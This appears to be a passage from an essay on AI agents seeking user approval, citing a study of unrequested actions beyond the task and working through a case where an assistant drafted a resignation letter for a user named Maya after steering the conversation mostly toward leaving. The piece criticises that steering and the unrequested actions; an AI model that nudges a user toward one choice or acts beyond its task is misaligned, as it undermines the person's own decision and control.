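When the agent asked, participants who had written rules approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action separately. Of the 245 unrequested actions, 148 went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. The participants who wrote rules still felt about as much in control as the others did. Their rules determined which actions they were asked to approve, so the study can't show that writing rules made them more lenient. Some may have chosen "ask" because the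 four categories were so broad.

For Maya, "ask me before anything important" would therefore add little, because the agent would ask at eleven at night, when she is least able to answer well. With "hold it until nine", she decides in advance that the agent will wait. Developers could offer a few specific rules like this, off by default, and make clear whether the user can cancel one on the spot. No one appears to have tested such rules on real decisions, so it isn't known how many people would set one or be glad of it later.

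### What the assistant should say to Maya

Maya's last message was "Okay, I guess I should just do it." She hasn't told the assistant to send anything. Her worries about her team and her pay are still unanswered, and she hasn't mentioned a deadline. If the assistant asked for a yes now, it would be asking at the end of a conversation in which it had repeated mostly one side. So it should wait, tell her why, and give her back the things it left out. It could write:

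> I haven't sent anything. I drafted a resignation letter, but I'm not sure you've decided, and I may have made it harder to tell. I asked mostly about your reasons for leaving, and when you mentioned going part-time, I just repeated my question. You told me you love your team and can't afford a gap in pay, and we never came back to either. We can talk about any of that now, or you can leave it for tonight. You can change, send or delete the draft.

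This contains no praise and doesn't ask her to choose between staying and leaving. It also doesn't argue for staying, which would just steer her in another way. She may find out from Dana next week that the hospital allows part-time work, or she may resign anyway.

She may also write back, "No, I've thought about all that. Send it." She has now given an instruction after hearing what the assistant left out. Because she may not be able to undo the resignation, the assistant is justified in asking one more question: "This will email your resignation to Dana, with June 30 as your last day, and the hospital may not let you withdraw it. Should I send it now, hold it until morning, or leave it as a draft?" If she answers "Now," the assistant should send it.
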